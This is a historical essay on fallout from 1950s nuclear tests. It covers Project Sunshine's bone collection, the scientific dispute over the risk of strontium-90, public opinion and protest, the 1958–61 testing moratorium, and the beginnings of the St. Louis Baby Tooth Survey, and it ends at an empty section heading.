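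ACHRE, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments that President Clinton set up in 1994, found the original plan in the files. RAND wanted only 12 human samples from each of six places: the Utah–Idaho border country, Kansas or Iowa, Boston, South America, England and Japan. A third would come from children under 10, a third from people aged 10 to 20 and a third from adults, with equal numbers of bones and teeth. Three laboratories analyzed the samples: Willard Libby's at the University of Chicago, Laurence Kulp's at Columbia University, and the AEC's own in New York. They also tested soil, alfalfa, rain and dairy products. One early batch included cheese from Wisconsin, clam shells from Long Island, a cat from Montana, a stillborn baby from Chicago and a rib "from a Harvard man".

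The AEC kept the worldwide survey secret, which made it hard to ask anyone for bones. Its staff told people abroad that they were studying natural radium in the human body. In December 1953 the head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation with this cover story and asked for help getting specimens from Brazil, Colombia, Peru, and Chile or Bolivia.

### Bones without consent

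The researchers most wanted bones from children, because children were building their skeletons from contaminated food. Libby suggested using stillborn babies, since families often left the bodies for the doctor to dispose of. By early 1954 his laboratory had results for 44 premature or stillborn babies from Chicago, but the project still lacked bones from older children. In January 1955 Libby, by then one of the AEC's five commissioners, told a closed meeting that anybody who knew "how to do a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country. *In 1950's, U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995), a New York Times report, made the remark public and noted that the collectors had no permission from next of kin.

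At the same meeting Kulp recommended Houston as a source of bodies and mentioned its "poverty cases". The Houston Press reported that the remark brought the city unwelcome attention when Harper's reprinted the transcript in 2001. Kulp had defended himself in a 1995 letter to ACHRE. He wrote that the bones came from medical schools, morgues and amputations, that Houston at the time placed no restrictions on the scientific use of unclaimed bodies, and that the material would have ended up as discarded ash anyway. He did not think measuring the strontium in some of the ash could be a moral, ethical or legal issue.

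Kulp may well be right about the law in Houston, but Alvarez and Mangano (2022) write that the project collected more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children in Europe and Australia whose parents had not consented. A parent might have agreed to a study of radium but refused one that served a weapons programme. Because of the cover story, even the people who were helping could not make that choice.

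Taking the samples without consent was wrong, but the total is sometimes exaggerated. ABC News' *World Wakes Up to Horrific Scientific History* reports more than 1,500 cadavers, many of them babies, and the Houston Press reports thousands of babies' corpses. The 1,500 were samples rather than whole bodies, and Kulp said some were pieces of bone from living patients' amputations.

### What the bones contained

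To measure strontium-90 in bone, a chemist burns the bone to ash, dissolves the ash and separates out the strontium. Strontium-90 decays into yttrium-90, which is also radioactive and has a half-life of less than three days. The chemist waits about two weeks for the yttrium to build up, extracts it, and counts its decays in a detector heavily shielded from cosmic rays, which would otherwise obscure the sample's faint radiation.

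The AEC had declassified much of Project Sunshine by the time *Strontium-90 in Man* (Kulp, Eckelmann and Schulert, 1957) reported results from about 500 of the samples. The world average in late 1955 was about 0.12 picocuries per gram of calcium, or one strontium-90 decay about every four minutes in each gram. The limit for people who worked with radioactive materials was 1,000 picocuries per gram, more than 8,000 times higher. But Kulp and his colleagues expected the average to rise roughly tenfold, to 1 or 2 picocuries per gram, from the strontium-90 that the tests had already released. The bone results matched their predictions from measurements of fallout and of how much strontium each step in the food chain filters out, which gave the forecast some support.

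The *New York Times* headline was "Study Discounts Risk In Nuclear Fall-Out". Someone worried about fallout could have taken a different message from the study, which implied that almost everyone on earth now had strontium-90 in their bones and would soon have more.

The average was also a poor measure of children's exposure, because adults dominated it and their levels were much lower. Kulp and Slakter estimated that the average American diet of 1957 contained about 6.5 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium. The body filters out about three quarters of the strontium-90, so bone built entirely from that diet would contain about 1.6 picocuries per gram of calcium. Young children would approach this level if their diet stayed the same for ten years. Newborn babies would have about half as much, and adults 20 to 30% as much.

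The AEC published much of this evidence itself. *HASL 42*, a report from its New York laboratory, tabulated strontium-90 in fallout, air, water, food and human bone without interpreting the data. The AEC collected the fallout on foot-square sheets of sticky paper at about 100 stations in the United States and half as many abroad. Edward Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), complained in 1955 that these sheets were a poor substitute for direct measurements of radiation, and that the best published fallout curves left out the periods when tests were going on. Despite these gaps, few scientists disputed that the contamination was worldwide.

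### Libby and Teller on a small risk

Libby made the AEC's case in an open letter of 25 April 1957 to Albert Schweitzer, the missionary doctor and Nobel peace laureate, whose appeal for an end to testing had been broadcast from Oslo the day before. *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron, 2003) describes the exchange in detail. Libby accepted that there was some risk but called it extremely small compared with others that people take every day. People who live a mile above sea level get twice the dose from cosmic rays that people on the coast get, and some kinds of brick give off many times more radiation than fallout did. If such doses mattered, Libby argued, there would be epidemics of cancer in places like Denver.

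Libby was right about the doses. Fallout at the time added perhaps a tenth to natural radiation, and people moved to Denver, where natural radiation was higher, without worrying about it. But that did not show the extra radiation was harmless. Libby's standard was "detectable effects", and any additional cancers in Denver would have been far too few to look like an epidemic. Nobody had yet studied the question carefully.

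He thought that if the United States stopped testing, it would fall behind in the weapons that protected the free world, and that this was far more dangerous than a little strontium. Strauss and senior Pentagon officials also believed that the country needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, as Burr and Montford describe.

Edward Teller, the physicist who did most to bring about the American hydrogen bomb, was even more dismissive of the danger. In *Life* magazine in February 1958, he and his colleague Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. Teller also promised that more tests would produce "clean" bombs, which would leave little fallout because nearly all their energy would come from fusion. That gave people who feared fallout a reason to support testing. But Teller had not always made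 clean bombs a priority. Alvarez and Mangano recount that in July 1954, four months after Bravo, he spoke enthusiastically to AEC advisers about a bomb of 10,000 megatons, more than 20 times the yield of all atmospheric tests combined. One of the advisers, a chemical engineer from MIT, was shocked because "it would contaminate the earth".

### Lewis's estimate for leukaemia

Geneticists were among the first scientists to object. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose, and he feared that fallout would damage human heredity. In June 1954 Alfred Sturtevant of Caltech told a scientific meeting that almost certainly no dose was too small to cause mutations. He allowed that the tests might be worth the risk, but he was angry that Strauss had said in a White House press release that the radiation was "far below the levels which could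 be harmful in any way to human beings."

Muller and Sturtevant's reasoning about heredity led Lewis to study cancer. If a mutation in a single body cell can start a cancer, and mutations rise in proportion to dose, then cancers might too. Most doctors assumed that harm did not rise in proportion to dose. One sleeping pill a night does little harm, for example, while a month's supply taken at once can kill. Many specialists thought that radiation would cause no leukaemia below a total dose of perhaps 50 roentgens (about half a gray).

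In a paper published in *Science* on 17 May 1957, Lewis examined leukaemia in four groups who had received large doses of radiation: atomic bomb survivors, patients given X-rays for arthritis of the spine, infants irradiated for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. In the bomb survivors and the arthritis patients, leukaemia rose roughly in a straight line with dose. The radiologists had received their radiation a little at a time over many years, so their bodies should have had a chance to repair the damage, yet each unit of dose seemed to cause about as much leukaemia as it had in Hiroshima. Lewis estimated that each rad (a hundredth of a gray) caused about 2 extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people. A separate estimate in the *British Medical Journal* that March was 3.

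Lewis then used his estimate to calculate that leukaemia would rise by 5 to 10% if everyone in the United States had as much strontium-90 in their bones as the recommended limit for the public, which was a tenth of the limit for radiation workers. He was attacking the limit rather than making a forecast, because actual levels were far lower. If the risk is proportional to the dose, the 1 or 2 picocuries per gram that Kulp's group expected would raise leukaemia by 0.05 to 0.2%. About 11,000 Americans died of the disease each year in the mid-1950s, so this comes to perhaps 5 to 20 more deaths a year, too few to detect statistically.

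The weakness in Lewis's argument was that his evidence came from doses much higher than those from fallout. By his own estimate, the radiologists may have received up to 0.1 rad a day, about nine times what the average person received from fallout in the whole of 1963, its worst year. Lewis saw no sign of a threshold, but one might still have existed below the doses he could study. George Beadle, who ran biology at Caltech and had pressed Lewis to publish, wrote that year that the human data were consistent with a straight line and also with a threshold. In "Loaded Dice", an editorial in *Science*, the journal's editor was less cautious and said that it was now possible to calculate the deaths from any increase in fallout "within narrow limits".

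Two scientists at AEC laboratories, the statistician A. W. Kimball and the biologist Austin Brues, published critiques the following year. Lewis said much later that the AEC had prompted the critiques. Their main objection was to extending the straight line down to very low doses, and it was sound even if Lewis was right about the AEC. But the AEC had no direct evidence for a threshold either, and it had been telling the public for years that fallout was harmless.

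### One in 20,000, or 150,000 deaths

Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist who had won the Nobel Prize in 1954, expressed these small risks as a number of deaths. He had seen a draft of Lewis's paper. After a lecture in Chicago, with a reporter in the room, somebody asked him how dangerous fallout was. He replied that the effect was relatively small, but that a British hydrogen bomb with 5 megatons of fission would cause 1,000 people to die of leukaemia. Libby soon wrote to ask how he had got the number, adding that the AEC probably knew more about fallout than Pauling did but less about leukaemia.

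Lewis's estimate easily produces a number of this size. If each of the 2.8 billion people then alive received a hundredth of a rad, the estimate implies 56 extra cases of leukaemia a year, or about 1,100 over 20 years. Pauling used this method repeatedly, in articles, a book and a petition that thousands of scientists signed. Whenever a supporter of testing said that fallout would kill only a tiny fraction of the people exposed, Pauling multiplied that fraction by the number of people.

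The two sides could argue for years without either making an arithmetic error, because Libby could truthfully call the risk to any one person trivial while Pauling truthfully called the total deaths a massacre. To use rounder figures, suppose that a series of tests gives 1 millisievert to each of 3 billion people, about the world's population in 1960, and that the risk of fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, a common modern estimate. Each person's added risk is then 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. If 20% of people die of cancer anyway, the tests raise that to 20.005%. Across 3 billion people, the added risk amounts to 150,000 deaths.

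Both statements depend on the linear no-threshold model, which no study possible in the 1950s could have tested at such low doses. Even if the model is right, it does not settle which of the two numbers policy should be based on. A 1 in 20,000 risk is a sensible guide for someone deciding whether to move to Denver, but governments deciding whether to test have more reason to look at the total, because they are deciding for 3 billion people. Libby's comparisons also ignored consent. People choose to live in brick houses, but a child in Peru had no say in the American, Soviet and British weapons programmes that put strontium-90 in her bones. Harrison Brown, a Caltech geochemist who answered Libby in the *Saturday Review*, objected above all to countries causing deaths "indiscriminately" all over the world. Libby believed that the tests made a far deadlier war less likely, and if he was right,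 even 150,000 deaths might be the smaller evil.

Beadle thought people's views about war largely determined what they said about fallout. He wrote that those who believed a bigger arsenal would prevent war tended to dismiss the biological danger as insignificant, while those who believed an arms race would cause war were tempted to support their position with "arguments that sound scientific but are not." Lewis was an exception. He said he had not been hoping for a result that would help stop the tests, and he pointed out that his estimate could reassure patients who needed radiation treatment, because each patient's risk was low.

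### The official reviews

In June 1956, committees of the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council reported on radiation. They reached similar and fairly reassuring conclusions about inherited damage but disagreed strongly about cancer from strontium-90. The American committee saw no reason to hesitate about levels of up to 100 picocuries per gram of calcium in everyone's bones, while the British committee wanted the matter reconsidered if levels rose much above 10. Higuchi's *Political Fallout* argues that this open disagreement tied fallout firmly to the question of a test ban.

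The AEC accepted part of the critics' case in private. In *AEC Staff Report on NAS Radiation Study*, Hirsch (1956) sent another official the AEC staff's summary of the American report. The summary included the finding that "there is no safe dose of radiation in genetic terms" and some praise for the AEC's fallout measurements. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, also wanted an assessment of the two reports, and the Atomic Energy Commission (1956), whose own tests were in dispute, provided it.

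Congress held its own hearings from 27 May to 7 June 1957. The chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, hoped they would help to maintain "good relations with our friends and allies throughout the world", according to his letter in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man* (1957). By Caron's account, they were the first congressional investigation into how radiation affects public health, and the published record runs to more than 2,000 pages. Lewis, who had published his paper ten days before the hearings opened, was the main witness for the view that no dose of radiation is too small to cause leukaemia. Several scientists also doubted that the permitted levels of strontium-90 were safe, which weakened Libby's favourite argument, that actual levels were far below the permitted ones.

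The United Nations had set up UNSCEAR in 1955. Higuchi describes how the United States and Britain, which had sponsored the committee as a purely technical body, tried to steer it towards a reassuring answer. Japanese and Soviet scientists resisted, and the discovery of highly contaminated rice in Japan helped them.

UNSCEAR's first report, in August 1958, called fallout a growing addition to the world's radiation that the people exposed could not control. It concluded that even the smallest doses might cause genetic damage, and perhaps illness in the exposed people themselves. The committee could not decide whether leukaemia had a threshold dose, so it calculated the number of cases from fallout both with a threshold, which gave zero, and without one. The members agreed that ending contamination from tests would benefit human health, but most rejected a Soviet proposal to call outright for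 the tests to stop, because they regarded that as a matter for governments.

By the time Congress held a second set of hearings in May 1959, the AEC had lost the argument over how long fallout stayed in the stratosphere. Libby had said that debris stayed there for five to ten years, long enough to spread fairly evenly around the world and for some of the strontium-90 to decay. In March 1959 Senator Clinton Anderson released a letter from a Defense Department official, General Herbert Loper, who said that half the debris left the stratosphere in about two years and that more strontium-90 was reaching the ground in the United States than anywhere else. UNSCEAR later estimated an even shorter average stay. Americans were therefore getting more of the fallout, and getting it sooner, than Libby had told them.

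The 1959 hearings did not settle the question of a threshold. Brues criticized the linear theory and reviewed the newest evidence, including a study by Alice Stewart at Oxford. Stewart's team had interviewed mothers of children who had died of leukaemia and, for comparison, mothers of healthy children. Children whose mothers had been X-rayed in pregnancy were about twice as likely to develop the disease. Such an X-ray gave the fetus perhaps a hundredth of a gray, so the study came much closer to fallout doses than Lewis's did. But it relied on mothers' memories, and a woman whose child has died may be more likely to remember an X-ray. A 1962 American study that used hospital records found a smaller increase, of about 40%. By then the subcommittee was tired of the subject. *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*, the record of later hearings, describes it as "belabored over the years" with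 arguments for and against a threshold.

### How the AEC lost the public's trust

The AEC measured fallout well and was right that the risk to any one person was small, but it damaged its credibility by so often claiming there was no risk at all. Strauss had said so in 1954, when geneticists already had good evidence against him. He had also been wrong about the Lucky Dragon's position and the health of its crew. So when Libby admitted in 1957 that no scientist thought the risk was zero, he sounded as if he was retreating. Lewis thought the AEC had chosen the wrong approach: "Better to state the risks than to tell people there is simply no danger."

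The AEC also treated some critics badly. In 1955 it kept Muller, a Nobel laureate, from speaking at a UN conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. It said the reason was that his paper mentioned Hiroshima, which was not a peaceful use. Muller sat in the audience during the genetics session, and the other scientists gave him a standing ovation. Two years later Lewis met several senior AEC officials on their way to see the editor of *Science*. He recalled that they wanted the journal to do something to counter his article.

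Secrecy made the dispute worse, and the AEC sometimes used it to manage public opinion. In February 1955 Libby told Congress that a planned survey of radioactivity in the Pacific would be classified as secret, partly to avoid reviving Japanese fears about contaminated fish and partly for military reasons, since the results could reveal details of the weapons. Secrecy about the survey's purpose also prevented outsiders from checking the AEC's assurances.

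Some of the AEC's own scientists resented their position. William Neuman ran an atomic research project at the University of Rochester and spoke for a panel of AEC experts at the 1959 hearings. In a 1973 letter, he wrote that the government had decided to test and the Division of Biology and Medicine then had to convince people that "fallout was good for them". He said this effort had nearly torn the division apart. For a time, the official name for a picocurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium was the "Sunshine Unit".

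From 1958, scientists and citizens in Minnesota, Wales and elsewhere tested their own food. According to Higuchi, they found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that their assurances lacked a sufficient scientific basis.

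## The first protests and the testing moratorium, 1954 to 1961

On 2 April 1954, less than three weeks after the Lucky Dragon reached port, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years. Protest helped bring about the pause, but most Americans wanted their country to stop only if the Soviet Union stopped too. When the Soviets resumed testing on 1 September 1961, American support for a halt collapsed.

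### Washington considers a halt

Nehru reasoned that disarmament would take years to negotiate and that governments could stop the explosions in the meantime. Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), a study of public opinion and arms control, describes two similar proposals that Americans had already made to their presidents. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, urged President Truman to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and offer the Soviet Union a ban on such explosions. Truman went ahead because a short delay would have meant waiting six months for suitable weather. In February 1954 AEC commissioner Thomas Murray proposed a moratorium to President Eisenhower, who turned him down and approved the Castle tests.

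Bush and Murray wanted to slow the arms race, but hardly anyone outside the government knew of their proposals. After Bravo, a halt to testing had public support abroad. More than 100 British Labour MPs signed petitions for a ban, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested to Eisenhower that the government look into stopping hydrogen bomb tests.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, rejected the idea on 30 April in *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954). According to the National Security Archive's summary, they believed that the United States had an "indeterminate advantage" in weapons technology, and that the Soviet Union could eliminate it by agreeing to a pause and then breaking the agreement. They thought any political benefit would soon fade, but the military damage would be "far-reaching".

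Eisenhower was less sure. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in May, according to Burr and Montford. He thought accepting a moratorium would put pressure on the Russians. He worried more about the damage fallout had done to his country's reputation than about fallout itself.

Dulles was the adviser most likely to support him, but by 25 May Dulles had changed his mind. Merchant (1954), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, noted Dulles's fears that a moratorium would slow American missile development, discourage scientists and perhaps backfire. In June, after a study by several departments, Eisenhower confirmed that he opposed a test ban. Public relations had been his administration's main response to the protests since the spring, and remained so until 1956. In the weeks after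 Bravo, the administration had shown a film of the first hydrogen bomb test on prime-time television, and Eisenhower had announced that the United States would not build bigger hydrogen bombs.

### Petitions and appeals

The largest protest began in Suginami, a residential ward of Tokyo, where women's groups, fishmongers and other residents started collecting signatures against hydrogen bombs in May 1954. The organisers kept the petition separate from the political parties so that both conservatives and communists could sign it. Other towns took it up, and by August 1955, when campaigners held a world conference in Hiroshima, more than 30 million people had signed, over a third of Japan's population. Few causes anywhere have collected so many names, although a petition measures public opinion less reliably than a poll because neighbours ask for the signatures and nobody counts the refusals.

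The signatures had more effect on the Japanese government than on the American one. In April 1954 Japan's foreign minister had said his country would not ask the United States to stop testing. In the spring of 1957 Japan's prime minister sent a special envoy to London to ask Britain to cancel its first hydrogen bomb tests, but Britain went ahead with them.

Scientists made their first big appeal on 9 July 1955, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in London. Albert Einstein had signed it in the last days of his life. The other nine signatories included Linus Pauling, the geneticist Hermann Muller and Joseph Rotblat, who had worked out Bravo's design from the Japanese data. The manifesto cited the Japanese fishermen as evidence of what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. It asked governments to give up war, and a test ban was not its main demand.

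In April 1956 Adlai Stevenson, running for president as a Democrat, told a meeting of newspaper editors that the United States should stop testing large hydrogen bombs. He returned to the subject in the autumn. Eisenhower, who had confidential State Department polls on the question, replied that Stevenson wanted the country to stop on its own and without inspections. This was not quite fair. One pollster that October described the proposal as an offer to stop "assuming Russia and England will do the same". But Stevenson did not stress that condition, and the Soviet government hurt him by pressing its own proposal to end tests during the campaign. Then Britain and France invaded Egypt and Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. Voters' attention shifted to these crises, and Eisenhower won 41 states.

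Graham thinks Stevenson delayed a test ban by tying it to a one-sided halt while officials were quietly working on a mutual one. That may be true of the autumn of 1956, but Stevenson also made testing a national political issue, and several new organisations soon took it up.

In April 1957 radio stations in dozens of countries broadcast an appeal by Albert Schweitzer, and Willard Libby of the AEC quickly replied. Schweitzer ran a hospital in Africa and belonged to neither side in the Cold War, so it was hard to dismiss him as a Soviet sympathiser. He asked ordinary people to demand that their governments reach an international agreement to stop testing. The next month Pauling began a petition for such an agreement, and in January 1958 he gave the United Nations the names of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. Most of them knew no more about radiation and leukaemia than he did,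 but with their support, critics could no longer describe him as a lone chemist arguing with the AEC's experts.

In the United States the most important organisation was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, describes how veteran peace activists planned it in 1957 and recruited the magazine editor Norman Cousins and the Quaker Clarence Pickett to lead it. SANE launched publicly that November with a large advertisement in the *New York Times*. In May 1960 thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden for a SANE rally, with speakers ranging from Alfred Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate, to the socialist Norman Thomas. Afterwards 5,000 of them marched with Thomas to the United Nations.

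### What Americans told the pollsters

In April 1954, with the Lucky Dragon's crew in hospital, 71% of Americans wanted to go ahead with the remaining hydrogen bomb tests. *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a fact sheet from the campaign group Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, lists two later Gallup polls, taken a year apart, in which support for stopping the tests fell from 64% to 28%. Most of that difference comes from the polls asking different questions.

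| Date | Question, in brief | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Call off the rest of the planned hydrogen bomb tests, or go ahead? | 71% go ahead | Graham |
| March 1955 | Continue American hydrogen bomb tests, or stop them now? | 80% continue, 15% stop | Graham |
| April 1957 | If all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop, should the United States agree? | 64% yes, 28% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
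| April 1958 | Should the United States stop testing? | 28% yes, 60% no | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| Late 1959 | Continue the temporary halt to testing? | 77% yes | Boyer |
| March 1960, Minnesota only | Is it a good or a poor idea to start testing again this year? | 28% good, 51% poor | Graham |
| September 1961, Minnesota only | Should the United States test, now that the Soviets have resumed? | 89% in favour | Graham |

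Most people rejected a halt to testing when a question mentioned only American tests, because they took it to mean stopping while the Soviet Union carried on, but most accepted an agreement that included the Soviet Union. In the March 1955 poll, 80% wanted to continue testing, yet about 62% of that group, or 50% of the whole sample, said it would be a good idea for all countries, including Russia, to sign an agreement to stop. If the 15% who wanted to stop at once would also have welcomed an agreement, as Graham reasonably assumes, 65% of Americans favoured a mutual ban two years before Schweitzer's appeal and the founding of SANE.

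In an April 1957 poll in Minnesota, 87% of respondents said they could not count on Russia to stop its tests if the United States stopped. Public support for a ban therefore depended on some way of detecting violations, and inspection would cause the negotiators more trouble than any other issue.

Fallout itself mattered less to the public than the campaigners hoped, though more people learned what it was. The share of Americans who could explain the word rose from 17% in March 1955 to 56% in November 1961. In April 1957, 52% thought that fallout from the tests was a real danger. But when Gallup asked people in 1959 to name the country's most important problem, only 1 to 3% mentioned nuclear testing. Boyer cites a survey from the same year in which 64% named war, especially nuclear war. Across about ten state and national polls from 1958 to 1963, Graham finds that only about 10 to 20% of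 people gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban.

Graham concludes that the campaigners chose the wrong argument. They talked about fallout and asked for a halt to American tests, when they could have asked for an agreement that most people already wanted. This is convincing as advice on campaigning, but it understates what the fallout scare achieved. Bush and Murray had proposed a halt without mentioning fallout, and they failed. Pollsters were asking about a test ban in 1955 because Bravo had made testing a public issue. Graham himself accepts that concern over fallout helped to set the terms of the debate.

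Opinion abroad is harder to measure but probably mattered more. The people of Japan and India had no weapons programme to protect, so they saw only benefits in a halt to American tests. Eisenhower was complaining about public opinion in these countries in 1954.

### How the moratorium came about

Eisenhower endorsed a test ban in 1957, after his re-election, partly because he disliked the cost of the arms race and partly because the public was increasingly worried about fallout, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. But he also asked for inspections and an end to the production of bomb material, which the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. That June he was inclined to accept a Soviet proposal for a pause of two or three years. AEC scientists talked him out of it by promising that more tests would produce clean bombs, explosives for peaceful uses and better battlefield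 weapons for Europe.

Several things then changed in favour of a ban. In 1957 the United States showed that it could test underground, so giving up atmospheric tests would hold back its weapons programme less than before. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik that October led Eisenhower to rely more on his Science Advisory Committee, whose members were much more supportive of a ban than the AEC's scientists. Lewis Strauss left the AEC in mid-1958. Dulles, who had grown doubtful about a ban in 1954, now supported one and cited world opinion as a reason.

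On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests and would not resume unless others continued. It had just finished a test series, and the Americans were about to begin one in the Pacific, so the Soviets gave up little for the time being. Eisenhower had wanted to put the Russians in the same position four years earlier. The American tests went ahead, and most Americans approved. In Minnesota that May, 62% wanted the tests to go ahead and 24% wanted them cancelled. Of those who wanted them cancelled, 44% gave the danger of fallout as their reason.

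Before deciding on a moratorium, Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with Khrushchev to ask scientists whether anyone could detect cheating. Delegates from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva that summer for the Conference of Experts and studied four kinds of evidence of a nuclear explosion: radioactive debris in the air, sound waves, shaking of the ground and a burst of radio waves. A test in the open air produces several of these, but a test deep underground may produce only the shaking, which can look like a small earthquake.

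The experts proposed a network of 170 control posts. They believed it could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT), about a fifteenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and 90% of underground tests of five kilotons or more. They did not settle who would staff the posts, or how an international body would decide when to send inspectors to investigate a suspicious tremor.

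Eisenhower found the report encouraging enough to act on. On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, he offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The Defense Department and the AEC objected. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October, then stopped while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva.

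Graham argues that fallout had little to do with this decision, because the public outcry began in 1954 and Eisenhower did not change course until 1957 or 1958. But the outcry grew after 1954. Far more people understood fallout by 1958 than in 1955, and Schweitzer, Pauling and the critics on strontium-90 all made their cases in the year or so before Eisenhower acted. The delay shows that fear of fallout was not enough on its own. Eisenhower also needed underground testing as a fallback, advisers who disagreed with the AEC, and a Soviet government willing to stop testing.

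### Why it collapsed

The moratorium was not backed by a treaty, and it soon weakened. Eisenhower extended it in 1959, but at the end of the year, after a bitter round of technical talks, he declared that the United States was free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. France, which had not agreed to the moratorium, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

That spring the negotiators in Geneva came close to an agreement that would have banned all tests except small underground ones, which a separate moratorium would have covered. They left the length of that moratorium and the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement was lost. The talks went on, but neither side would give way on inspections.

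Pressure to resume testing grew in both countries. In the United States it came from the Pentagon, the weapons laboratories, and politicians of both parties, including former President Truman and Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York. Eisenhower advised his successor, John F. Kennedy, to resume testing. Kennedy did not want to, but he approved detailed preparations. In late 1959, 77% of the public had wanted the halt to continue, but by June 1961 a majority favoured new American tests, even though the Soviets had not yet resumed.

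Graham takes this as proof that the moratorium never had firm support and that Kennedy was therefore too weak to defend it. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the 77%. Gallup's question that November described the halt as an agreement between the United States and Russia, and people supported it on those terms. They lost interest when the talks produced no treaty and relations got worse. Boyer notes the same pattern throughout these years, with opposition to testing rising when tension with the Soviet Union eased and falling when it increased.

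Khrushchev, not American opinion, ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin and under pressure from his own military. The Soviet Union carried out about 50 atmospheric tests in 60 days, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had almost certainly spent months preparing them while the moratorium was still in force. The Joint Chiefs had warned of much the same thing in 1954, although they had not foreseen that the pause would last almost three years.

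The protesters had no way to stop Khrushchev. Soviet citizens could not vote him out, set up their own version of SANE or read an independent estimate of what the tests would do to their children. Foreign criticism did not deter him either. On the day the tests resumed, Nehru and the leaders of other countries outside the two Cold War blocs opened a conference in Belgrade. Their final declaration asked all countries to observe the moratorium again, without naming the Soviet Union, which had just broken it. In Washington, some officials feared that the United States would suffer more than the Soviet Union if it tested in the atmosphere. Time's *The Atom* described their worry that neutral countries would gladly switch from criticizing Khrushchev to criticizing the Americans, because the Americans paid attention to criticism and he did not.

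Public pressure therefore fell mostly on the American government, which was already more inclined to listen, but a moratorium needed both governments. Once the Soviet Union resumed testing, the pressure lost its effect on the American government too, because the public had only wanted a halt that both countries observed. When Kennedy ordered underground tests in September 1961, 89% of Minnesotans supported American testing.

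People still worried about fallout. More Americans than ever could explain what it was, and many believed that it caused cancer, although 61% thought in November 1961 that there was not yet enough radiation in the air to be dangerous. That month more people opposed resuming American atmospheric tests than supported it, even though the Soviets had just carried out dozens. This reluctance may have helped Kennedy keep American tests underground for seven months. But by March 1962 a clear majority wanted atmospheric tests too, and the United States resumed them in April.

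## The St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey

Families in St. Louis began sending their children's baby teeth to a group of local scientists and volunteers more than three years before the United States resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. The group measured how much strontium-90 the children had absorbed, and by 1970 it had collected some 320,000 teeth. Popular accounts often credit the group with the Limited Test Ban Treaty. According to the St. Louis Beacon's *Baby teeth from the '50s still helping medicine* (2008), the rising radioactivity of the teeth helped convince President Kennedy to sign it. But the most quoted result, a 50-fold increase, could not have influenced him, because it comes from children who were still babies when he signed and had not yet lost a tooth.

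### Why baby teeth

The idea for the survey came from Herman Kalckar, a Danish biochemist at Johns Hopkins University. In August 1958 he proposed in *Nature* that health agencies in every country collect milk teeth and measure their radioactivity. He took care to say he was expressing no opinion about weapons tests.

Teeth had several advantages over bones. Researchers got bones mostly from the dead, in small and irregular numbers, and the AEC's Project Sunshine had taken many without the families' consent. Every child sheds baby teeth, and parents can hand them over. The crown of a baby tooth forms before birth and during the first year of life. Its mineral then stays as it is, whereas bone keeps replacing itself. A tooth therefore records how much strontium-90 the mother and baby took in around the time of birth.

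The disadvantage was the wait, since children lose their first teeth at about six or seven. The teeth falling out in 1958 had therefore formed around 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. The collection was also urgent because, as The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* explains, researchers needed those early teeth as a baseline and families were throwing them away.

The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information (CNI), formed that spring, was ready to start. Its founders included Barry Commoner, a biologist at Washington University who had helped draft Linus Pauling's petition against testing. Commoner wrote to Pauling that the committee would give the public the facts about fallout "so that people can decide for themselves". According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the committee had 185 founding members, including 93 women and 36 doctors. They had a local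 reason to worry, because the US Public Health Service tested milk from five cities and found the most strontium-90 in St. Louis.

Alvarez and Mangano (2021), in *I gave my baby tooth to science*, describe the survey as a deliberate combination of research and political campaigning. The Committee for Nuclear Information (CNI), in its booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* from about 1960, promised only accurate information on the known effects of radiation. Both descriptions are partly true. CNI's leaders wanted the tests to stop, and Friedlander's list of press cuttings about his father's work for the committee, in *CNI & the Baby Tooth Survey*, includes a local newspaper report from August 1962 that the group had urged an end to the nuclear race. But a survey could get into every school in the city, which a campaign leaflet could hardly have done.

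### How the survey worked

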